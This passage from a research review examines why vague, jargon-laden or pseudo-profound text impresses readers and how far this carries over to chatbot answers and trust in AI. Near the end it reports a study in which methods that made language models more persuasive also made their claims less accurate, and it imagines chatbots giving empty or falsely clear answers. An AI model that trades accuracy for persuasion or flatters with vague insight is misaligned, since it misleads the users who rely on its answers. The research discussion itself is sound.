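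Other data agree only in part. In a Swedish sample that Evans and colleagues cite, receptivity was associated with social rather than economic conservatism. Among the Americans in the 2015 Study 2, support for free markets correlated weakly with receptivity (0.16), but people with moderate views on markets were more receptive than those at either extreme. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative did not reliably predict receptivity. The evidence is stronger for social conservatism than for economic conservatism, at least for mystical sentences. Social conservatism is also associated with faith in intuition, so politics itself may explain little of the receptivity.

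### Readers who trust their own judgement

*Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies by Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues, which suggest that a company would learn little by asking users whether they can spot empty prose. The researchers asked 596 Slovak adults in the first study and 433 in the second to sort statements into profound and not profound, and to estimate how well they and other people had done. The worst performers overestimated their scores and tended to think they had done better than others, while the best performers underestimated their scores.

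Some of this is arithmetic, because if everyone guessed 14 out of 20 regardless of ability, those who scored 8 would look overconfident and those who scored 18 would look underconfident. But even then, people would have little idea how good they are at the task. Participants with higher self-esteem gave themselves higher estimates but were no more accurate. Verbal ability did predict accuracy. PsyPost (2023) reports that more receptive people also overestimated their success on other tasks, including word puzzles that the researchers had made impossible to solve.

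Čavojová and colleagues found that people who said they often bullshitted others to persuade or impress them were worse at telling the statements apart. In Littrell's corporate studies, people impressed by empty jargon were also more likely to use misleading language to impress others. People with Machiavellian traits (a readiness to manipulate others) were an exception in the Slovak data. They reported more bullshitting but were better at detecting it, so at least some of them may be doing it deliberately. All of these findings rely on people admitting that they bullshit or mislead others.

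### Descriptions that fit everyone

Vague text can also convince people by seeming to be about them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In Forer's classroom demonstration, 39 students rated the accuracy of the personality sketch at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. One line described them as extroverted and sociable at times, and introverted and reserved at others. Nearly anyone can remember occasions of both kinds, which makes the line feel accurate.

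Unlike "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", a statement such as "You are sometimes reserved" is clear and probably true. It would pass Cohen's negation test, since most people would disagree if they read that they were never reserved. But it would be just as true of other people. A researcher who searched a chatbot's answers only for unclarifiable sentences would therefore miss it, and would do better to show the same answer to a different user and ask whether it fits her too.

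People accept vague descriptions of themselves more readily when they believe the description was written for them, when they trust its source, and when it is mostly flattering. A chatbot can easily meet all three conditions, particularly after a user has spent ten minutes telling it about her life. The effect is also so widespread that it matters less who the reader is.

### What is known about AI users

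In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested which people believe an AI system's predictions about them. The 238 participants filled in made-up astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants, chosen at random, got favourable predictions and the other half unfavourable ones.

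Participants generally found the predictions convincing. Lee and colleagues estimate that women with a bachelor's degree, the baseline group, rated the validity of a favourable AI prediction 5.1 out of 7 on average. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, and personality psychology scored about the same. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, so favourability affected ratings more than the source did.

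Some of the traits linked with receptivity also mattered in Lee and colleagues' study. People with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI predictions as more valid, by about 0.4 points for each standard deviation of belief. Liking AI had a similar effect (about 0.35 points). But cognitive style, measured with a reflection test and a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, had no significant effect. If anything, analytic people rated the AI predictions as slightly more valid, and the estimated effects on reliability and usefulness ratings were close to zero. The best predictor in the meta-analysis may therefore not apply to AI. A prediction about someone's own investing at least makes a claim, and a careful reader may find nothing wrong with it.

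People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a kind of superstition. Response bias could also produce this correlation, since each participant rated three similar predictions on the same scales. But it can't fully explain the correlation, because liking AI raised ratings of the astrological predictions much less than ratings of the AI ones.

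It is unclear whether knowing about AI makes readers less receptive. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that familiarity with AI changed belief. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students in the UK for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, while those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. These findings are compatible, since a person can be familiar with AI without knowing how it works. The frequent users may also have used ChatGPT more because they already trusted it.

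Neither study measured receptivity, and Lee and colleagues varied the source and tone of the predictions but not how vague they were. Almost everything here about which readers a vague chatbot answer would impress is therefore inferred from research that did not involve AI. This inference is reasonable because people who admire random sentences also admire Chopra's tweets, and chatbots can write in the same style. But a reader's feelings about AI could easily outweigh her feelings about the style. *How Information Quality Shapes Trust and Information-Seeking Behavior In AI Chatbot Interactions* (Unlutabak, Velioğlu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to compare people's trust in an AI assistant that gives clear or vague answers during a trivia task. If participants also filled in the receptivity scale, researchers could see whether the people who admire random sentences are the ones who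 keep trusting the vague assistant.

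## Experiments that change the wording, presentation or source

To find out what makes a text impressive, researchers have to change the text and see whether people's ratings change, because correlations between people's traits and their ratings can't show this. Researchers have changed how the text looks, which words it uses and who supposedly wrote it. Many of these experiments start from the idea of processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read and understand.

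### How ease can pass for truth

Fluency affects a judgement in three steps. First, reading feels easy or hard, and ease is mildly pleasant. When Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001) showed people degraded drawings of everyday objects, the drawings that were easier to recognise produced more activity in a muscle used for smiling. Second, the reader mistakes the cause of the feeling, because people notice such feelings more readily than their causes. Someone who struggles with a page because she is tired may blame the page. Third, she uses the feeling to answer the question she is considering. Ease suggests that she has seen a statement before or that it is true, depending on which she is judging. The feeling loses much of its influence once she spots its real cause, such as a bad font.

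It is reasonable to judge a text partly by how easy it is to process. Schwarz (2018) points out that material is easier to process when it is coherent and fits what the reader already believes, so ease can stand in for a more demanding check of the argument. The shortcut fails when the ease comes from other features of the text. A language model writes smooth, grammatical sentences whether or not they make a point, so smoothness is a poor clue to the quality of its answers.

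Changes in wording can have very little effect on judgements of truth, though. University of Marburg's *New article on the syntactic complexity of truth judgements* (2024) summarises three experiments by Schmidt and Heck. In the first two, people took longer to process statements with complex syntax but found them no less true. In the third, which used improved statements of equal length, they judged the simple ones true slightly more often. Abstract wording may not make a statement seem much less true either. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that concretely worded statements seem truer than abstract ones, but two later replications, with 466 people in total, found differences of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero.

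### Nonsense in a hard-to-read font

*Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit* (Tracy, Porot and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fluency, or ease of reading, affects ratings of meaningless text. Each participant saw half the texts in Calibri, a plain font, and half in Vladimir Script, which imitates ornate handwriting. Participants rated how profound, meaningful, understandable and believable each text was, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

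| Study | Participants | Texts | Plain font | Script font | Published effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 60 random New Age sentences | 4.84 | 4.66 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 141 | 20 random postmodernist paragraphs | 5.11 | 4.92 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 250 | the 60 sentences from Study 1 | 3.65 | 3.48 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 185 | 10 random sentences, 10 inspirational quotations | 4.59 | 4.49 | 0.11 (not significant) |

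The paragraphs in Study 2 were five or six sentences long and came from the Postmodernism Generator, a website that assembles fake academic essays. They are closer in length to a chatbot's answer than anything in the 2015 studies. The font affected them about as much as it affected single sentences.

That difference was small, at 0.09 to 0.14 standard deviations of the ratings in the first three studies. The published effect sizes reflect how consistently the font shifted the ratings, not how large the shift was. Ease of reading also sways people more when it changes from one text to the next, as it did here, so the font would probably matter even less to someone reading a whole conversation in one typeface. Superstition predicted profundity ratings far better, with a correlation of 0.80 in Study 1, although the correlation was only 0.32 for the random sentences in Study 4, where the participants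 were students.

Tracy and colleagues think the script made people read more analytically and so notice that the sentences were empty. Participants may instead have given up on the script and rated the sentences lower without reading them. Reading times in Study 3 count against this, since a typical participant spent about 11.3 seconds on a sentence in script and 9.9 seconds on one in Calibri. But ornate script takes longer to decipher anyway, so the extra time doesn't show that people were thinking harder.

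Study 4 is a better test because participants rated both nonsense and real quotations. If the script prompts analysis, it should lower ratings of nonsense more than ratings of quotations, whereas if it only makes reading less pleasant, it should lower both. The script had no significant effect on ratings overall, and there was no sign that its effect differed between the two kinds of statement (p = 0.67). Participants' sensitivity, the gap between their ratings of quotations and of nonsense, didn't depend on the font either.

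Tracy and colleagues then added reading time to the analysis and reported that the font did matter (p = 0.007). This result is hard to accept because their model lets the font's effect vary with the logarithm of reading time in milliseconds, and the reported effect is for a logarithm of zero, which is a reading time of one millisecond. At a typical reading time of 12 seconds, the published coefficients imply almost no effect (0.59 − 0.06 × 9.4 ≈ 0.03). The same problem explains why participants in this model seemed to prefer nonsense to quotations, which Tracy and colleagues call surprising. The actual averages were 4.07 for nonsense and 5.01 for quotations.

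The longer people spent on a random sentence, the lower they rated it, and this link was much weaker for quotations. The script font doesn't seem to have caused it, since it was about equally strong in both fonts (−0.47 in script, −0.50 in Calibri). Reading times weren't assigned, so the link has two possible explanations. Thinking longer may expose a meaningless sentence, or people may linger over sentences they have already failed to understand.

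### Do hard fonts make people think?

The idea that a hard-to-read font makes people think more analytically goes back to a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues with 40 Princeton students. Those who read the Cognitive Reflection Test in such a font solved 2.45 of its three problems on average, against 1.90 for those who read it in a normal font. Several bestselling books repeated the finding.

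*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Across 7,367 people, average scores were 1.42 with the hard font and 1.43 with the normal one. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit, and all of it came from one problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and 4 of 20 in the normal font. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved that problem, which suggests that the original control group did unusually badly by chance.

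The hard-to-read font might make people think harder without raising their scores, if the problems are too difficult for the extra thought to help. To check this, Meyer and colleagues told participants in two of the experiments that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Even among the 2,145 people who could solve all three problems with that hint, first-attempt scores were practically identical in the two fonts. People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read font (53 seconds against 50), as they did in the studies by Tracy and colleagues. Meyer and colleagues doubt that this reflects deeper reasoning, partly because the font had no effect in a separate experiment on pupil dilation, which usually accompanies mental effort.

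Tracy and colleagues suggest that hard-to-read fonts might help with verbal problems even if they don't help with numerical ones. Other evidence makes this unlikely. Meyer and colleagues list one successful and four failed attempts to replicate a benefit for verbal syllogisms. They also failed to replicate a benefit for the "Moses" question, which asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (the Ark was Noah's). Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit for either type of problem.

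These results contradict the explanation for the lower ratings in the first three studies by Tracy and colleagues, but not the ratings themselves. A script font can make a sentence slightly less appealing without making its reader more critical. If that happened, displaying a chatbot's answers in an awkward font would be a bad defence against empty prose, because it would make the good answers less appealing too.

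### Long words and irrelevant brains

Many people seem to believe that difficult prose makes its author look clever. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that needlessly complicated language makes the author seem less intelligent.

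In one experiment, Oppenheimer took excerpts from applications to study English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Seventy students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, versions with a third of the words replaced averaged −0.17, and the fully altered versions averaged −2.1.

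Replacing words with longer synonyms can make prose clumsy, so Oppenheimer also replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. The 85 students in this experiment rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. Clumsy substitution can't explain the higher rating for the simplified version. In a third experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and those who read the simpler one rated the author as more intelligent.

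The evidence is weaker than this consistency suggests. Oppenheimer gives p-values below 0.05 for the application essays and the Descartes translations, but the reported test statistics correspond to about 0.09 and 0.06. All the participants were Stanford students, and there seems to be no direct replication. Oppenheimer also cautions that experts may find their field's jargon easy to read and may see a writer who doesn't use it as an outsider.

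Hard-to-read print can even improve readers' opinion of an author. When Oppenheimer printed an essay with low toner, 27 students rated the writer as more intelligent (5.0, against 4.0 for a clean copy). Oppenheimer suggests that the students knew the faint print wasn't the writer's fault and overcorrected for it.

Research on neuroscience seems to point the opposite way, suggesting that technical language can make a weak explanation more convincing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original 2008 experiments by Weisberg and colleagues. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others. For some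 participants, the explanation also claimed that brain scans traced the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts, who liked good explanations less when they included it.

The general effect has held up well. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople's ratings. The claim that neuroscience mainly helps bad explanations is less well supported. Väth and colleagues gave the "curse of knowledge" item to 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022. On a scale from −2 to 2, adding neuroscience barely changed the average rating of the bad explanation (from −0.04 to 0.07) and made the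 good one less satisfying (from 0.83 to 0.28). They then tested all 18 of the original items online with 430 people. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and it did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones. The choice of item affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did.

### Smooth sentences, obscure content

Oppenheimer's results and the neuroscience results are compatible because the researchers changed different things. Oppenheimer made a text harder to read while keeping its content roughly constant. The neuroscience sentence is easy enough to read, and it seems to add a physical cause that the explanation lacked. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes work by Weisberg and colleagues in which any reference to the brain produced the effect, even without jargon.

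The prestige of neuroscience doesn't seem to be the main reason for its appeal either. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, suggest that laypeople regard the brain as the best explanation for anything mental. People also seem to like explanations that appear to contain more. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that their 322 participants were more satisfied with longer explanations, although Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone didn't account for the appeal of neuroscience. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people even prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing being explained.

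Text might impress readers most when its sentences are easy to read but their meaning is hard to specify. "Delay is the soul's way of listening" has simple words and grammar, so nothing slows readers down until they ask what it means. If this account is right, the invented mystical answer about procrastination should impress more people than the jargon-laden one, with its "motivational architecture" and "affective loop".

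Some of the evidence doesn't fit, however. The postmodernist paragraphs that Tracy and colleagues used are hard to read in any font, yet they averaged about 5, slightly above the shorter sentences in Study 1, though the participants were different. Tracy and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken the difficulty as a sign of deeper meaning.

Readers' expectations also matter. In *The virtues of opaque prose*, Galak and Nelson made texts feel harder to read by changing the font or the reader's facial expression. People rated the difficult text higher in quality when they thought its source aimed to inform than when they thought it aimed to entertain. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) likewise argue that the effect of fluency depends on people's expectations, their beliefs about mental effort and what they want to know. A user may therefore tolerate a chatbot's hard-to-follow explanation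 of quantum physics but be annoyed by an equally difficult recipe.

A direct test of whether easy prose makes obscure content more convincing would need four versions of the same answer, combining clear or obscure content with easy or difficult prose. If it does, difficult prose should reduce the persuasiveness of the obscure version more than that of the clear one. The experiments here vary either the content or the prose, but not both, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

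### Who supposedly said it

An author's name can also change how a reader interprets a difficult passage. Sperber explains this in terms of trust. Readers normally expect a passage to be worth the effort of understanding it. If one by an unknown author makes no sense, a reader can conclude that it isn't. If she trusts the author, she is more likely to assume that she has missed the thought, and the harder it is to find, the deeper she supposes it is. She also credits the author with anything interesting she comes up with while trying to understand the passage. Admirers hear one another's praise, and few want to admit that they understand nothing. Their admiration raises the author's standing, which gives readers more reason to trust the next obscure passage.

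In Oppenheimer's experiment with the two translations, half of the students were told that the author was Descartes. They rated the author's intelligence about 1.7 points higher than students who thought the author was anonymous. The simpler translation raised ratings by only about 0.8 points. But students who knew they were reading Descartes had other reasons to think the author was intelligent. The simpler translation also got higher ratings under his name, so difficult wording didn't help even when students knew the author was famous.

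Hoogeveen and colleagues tested the effect of a source on meaningless text more directly, by showing more than 10,000 people in 24 countries obscure statements attributed to either a spiritual guru or a scientist. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports that people around the world were more impressed by the scientist. The difference was largest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find significance in the statements of both. The text was equally mystical in both cases, so a reader who distrusts gurus may still be open to the same words from a source she respects. Tracy and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Gligorić and Vilotijević on how knowing who said something affects how profound it seems, for both real quotations and random sentences.

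An AI system could benefit from the same kind of trust. Participants in Lee and colleagues' experiment believed AI predictions more than astrological ones, but those predictions weren't obscure. Researchers could test whether people find depth in an AI system's obscure remarks by attributing the same random sentences to a chatbot, a scientist and a guru. The chatbot's earlier answers might matter more than its label. Someone who has had twenty good answers about spreadsheets from a chatbot has some reason to assume that its next answer, about the meaning of her divorce, also makes sense.

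In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues. The models persuaded most when they packed their messages with checkable claims, so vagueness isn't the best way to change people's minds, even when the prose is smooth and readers trust it. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

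This is strong evidence against the idea that people generally respond best to vague AI output, though it concerns political opinions. When people are deciding whether to support a policy, they want reasons, and a model that offers twenty of them looks well informed. But someone who asks why she keeps putting off her work may want insight or comfort, and a persuasion experiment doesn't measure whether she would find an answer profound. Checkable claims also don't help a reader who never checks them. The number of facts may impress her in much the same way that a mention of the frontal lobe impresses other readers.

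## Experiments on feeling that one understands

Readers can misjudge both a text and their own understanding. Someone can finish a chatbot's answer feeling that she now knows why she procrastinates, and not realize that she doesn't until a friend asks her to explain it. Psychologists call this false sense of understanding how something works the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

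Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, described the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

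People rated their understanding of something lower after explaining it than before. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015) quotes Rozenblit and Keil's finding that ratings also fell when participants knew in advance that they would be tested, so the higher initial ratings weren't simply carelessness from people who thought nobody would check.

The drop was largest for causal mechanisms. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe it as much smaller for facts (such as national capitals) and narratives (such as film plots), and absent for procedures (such as cooking pasta). This may be because people test some kinds of knowledge more often than others. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru will try to recall it, so her rating already includes a test. Someone who cooks pasta has already tested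 whether she can. But few people have ever had to explain a zipper, and they use one so easily that they may think they know how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday language blurs the difference between knowing how to use something and knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

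Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so not all of the drop comes from finding a gap in one's knowledge of a particular thing. Failing to explain how a zipper works seems to make people doubt their understanding more generally.

The illusion of explanatory depth is an unchecked belief about how well one could explain something without a text at hand. It differs from processing fluency, the feeling that a text is easy to read. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding of zippers before reading anything about how zippers work, so easy prose can't have caused their confidence. An easily read answer may well encourage the illusion, but a student who struggles through a difficult page on photosynthesis can still overestimate how well she could explain it.

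A vague text can leave a reader's belief that she understands it untested for years. If a user tries to write down what she would do in the first ten minutes of work and can't, she learns that evening that something is missing. The answer about the listening soul gives her no similar way to find out that she hasn't understood it.

### Explaining nonsense

If vague text is convincing because readers have not checked whether they understand it, asking them to explain it should make it less convincing. Shane Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang tested this in three studies, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*. Participants rated statements, wrote in as much detail as possible what each one meant and the reasons for their rating, and then rated the statements again.

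| Study | Participants | Statements | Rated for | Did explaining lower ratings of the bad statements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | Pseudo-profound and motivational | Profundity | Yes |
| 2a | 143 | Pseudo-profound and motivational | Profundity | Yes |
| 2b | 138 | Scientific nonsense and real science | Truth | No |
| 3a and 3b | 130 and 112 | Fake and real news headlines | Accuracy | No |

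People might lower a rating because they are seeing a sentence for the second time, or because they guess that the researchers want them to. But either effect should also have lowered ratings of the science and the news, so the contrast between the experiments is more informative than the drop alone.

Littrell suggests that reflection works only when people already know something about the topic, or when a claim seems suspicious enough to put them on guard. That seems right, but the result of trying to explain a statement also depends on what kind of statement it is. A reader who can't say what "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" means has good reason to think the sentence is at fault, since it uses no specialist knowledge. She can't explain a garbled law of physics either, but she couldn't have explained a genuine one, so her failure is little help in telling which she is reading. She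 can easily explain what a fake headline means, even though it is false.

Littrell says that when people feel unable to judge a claim, they may rely on its source. Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to authorities, such as famous scientists or mainstream news outlets. In some cases, nonsense attributed to an authority was nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source, even after participants had reflected on it.

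### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Explaining can counter the effect of technical language, though, if people explain the right thing. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read circular explanations, which only restated what they were supposed to explain. One said that candy can spark when crushed because "candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide". Other participants read explanations that gave some or all of the steps between crushing and light.

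The table shows by how many points jargon raised or lowered ratings, compared with the plain text. Cruz and Lombrozo either added jargon to the plain text or replaced some of it with jargon.

| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon replacing text | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon replacing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
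| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and they were still less satisfying than complete ones. In the version where jargon replaced plain text, people were more satisfied with an explanation they found harder to comprehend.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. Readers reported fewer gaps when jargon was present, and this perception accounted for much of the added satisfaction. Made-up terms such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so readers can't have been learning anything from the words. Readers also took jargon as a sign of expertise, but perceived expertise alone doesn't explain the effect, because they did the same for complete explanations, which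 jargon did not make more satisfying.

In one experiment, 512 people rated their satisfaction with two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, then wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena and rated the originals again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the explanation with jargon and rose by 0.13 for the plain one. Asking a follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer also reduced the appeal of jargon.

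This seems to conflict with Littrell's result for scientific nonsense, but the tasks were different. Littrell's participants explained a statement and judged whether it was true, which takes knowledge of physics. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants tried to explain why candy sparks and judged whether they had received a satisfying answer. They didn't need to know what a lepton is to notice that they still couldn't explain the sparks. Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment was also much larger, so it was more likely to detect a modest drop.

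The asker who got the jargon-laden answer about procrastination would therefore do better to return to her own question than to puzzle over the answer. If she can't say what "motivational architecture" means, she may assume that a psychologist could. But if she tries to use the answer to explain why she put off her report on Tuesday and it doesn't help, she has reason to doubt the answer itself.

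### Longer answers and greater confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model's explanations help people judge its answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers, which participants couldn't see. They deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure.

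In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. The last two columns show how well each set of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the area under the curve (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model and questions | Answers correct | Model's own probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
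| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none,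 and the statistical test favoured no difference.

These long explanations weren't necessarily vague. One discusses two carts that collide and stick together, and anyone who knows some mechanics could check it. Most participants didn't have the knowledge to check such things, so a specific explanation was about as hard for them to check as an obscure one. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with the model's 39% on those questions.

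Participants were less confident in an answer when it included "I am not sure" and more confident when it included "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that expresses its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings where the wording had matched the model's actual confidence. In that selection, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accurate statements of doubt therefore helped participants judge the answers in a way that extra explanation didn't. Today's models would get far more of these questions right, so confident readers would be wrong less often, but they wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

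### Felt and tested understanding after using AI

People can be confident in an answer without thinking they understand it. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, directly measured how well people think they understand by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's method. They gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which replied with explanations prepared in advance. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group read nothing. All the students rated on a seven-point scale how well they could explain the answer, wrote an explanation, and then rated what they had written.

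The ChatGPT group's ratings fell the most, by 0.54 points more than those of the students who read the same text and 0.90 points more than the control group's. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the ChatGPT group wrote less accurate explanations than the readers did, so their lower second ratings may have been justified and their initial expectations too high.

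Both groups received identical text, so vague wording can't explain the difference between them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that trust in an authority could strengthen this belief. The students may also have skimmed a chatbot's reply more than they would a page of reading. The result needs repeating because each group had about 34 students and the comparison with readers had a p-value of 0.03.

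People also overestimate how well they do with a chatbot's help. In a study led by Aalto University in Finland, participants used ChatGPT on 20 logic questions in the style of the American law school admission test. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, they did better than people working alone, but typically thought they had got about 17 right when they had got about 13. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that this overestimation occurred across the board. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Most accepted the chatbot's output with little checking. The researchers suggest the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible cause. But someone who pastes in a question and copies out the answer may know that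 she doesn't understand it, and be wrong only about how reliable ChatGPT is.

A programming experiment gave a more encouraging result. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used a coding agent, which can write and change code by itself, with people who used a chatbot. The agent users understood their code less well and generally reported understanding it less, although they were just as able to extend it. Across participants, felt understanding correlated positively with scores on both the comprehension questions and the extension task. This shows that people using AI can have some idea of how much they understand, but they may still be overconfident, since the correlation would be the same if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount. Programming may make it easier to judge one's understanding because a misunderstanding soon shows up when the code doesn't run.

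Felt understanding on its own is harder to interpret. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed people charts of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.47 standard deviations, measured on the differences between each person's two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 68% of people felt that they understood more. Trust in the system also rose. Whether these increases are good depends on whether people could also predict the system's decisions better or only felt that they could. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, had already asked whether non-technical users are prone to this illusion, because such systems often explain one prediction at a time and leave users to work out how the whole system behaves.

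### When a feeling of clarity ends the search

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, gives a reason why a false sense of understanding matters. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that they often rely on their feelings, continuing while they feel confused and stopping when things feel clear. This habit is sensible, but anything that produces the feeling of clarity too early will stop people before they find the flaws.

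Ease of reading is only a small part of this feeling. According to Nguyen, someone who comes to understand a subject also feels scattered facts fit together, and afterwards finds it easy to classify new cases and explain them to others. A system of thought can provide all of this without being true. Makers who don't care about truth even have an advantage, because they can design the system entirely around what feels satisfying. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, in which a single plot explains every disagreement, and official scores such as the Human Development Index, which reduces the quality of life in a country to one number.

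Vague language can work in this way. Once the asker has accepted that her "motivational architecture" is misaligned, she can explain any missed deadline by saying that it is still misaligned. But the conspiracy theories and the scores are mostly not vague, and an obscure sentence sometimes keeps a reader thinking, as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" did for Dalton's Buddhist friend. On Nguyen's account, obscurity ends an inquiry only when the reader feels satisfied.

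Nguyen calls this a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and the experiments here support only parts of it. Cruz and Lombrozo found that people perceived fewer gaps in an empty explanation when it contained jargon, but they didn't measure whether people stopped looking for a better one. It is also uncertain how long false clarity lasts. A bad theory of bridge-building fails when the bridges fall down, as Nguyen says, but mistakes about morality and value have no such obvious test, and mistakes in personal advice are somewhere in between.

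If Nguyen is right, asking people to explain themselves won't always help. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory can explain it fluently and at length, and may finish more confident. Similarly, Littrell's participants could restate the fake headlines without difficulty.

Clear answers, not just vague ones, can therefore give people a false sense of understanding. Suppose a chatbot told the asker, "You put off work because your parents praised you too much." That is clear, easy to remember and could explain every wasted afternoon. She might accept it and never notice that she dreads the meeting her report is for. A test that penalised only vagueness would give this answer full marks, and might even score it above a reply in which the chatbot admitted that the cause wasn't obvious yet and asked what happens when she sits down to start.

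## Controlled tests of whether models drift into mystical or technical language

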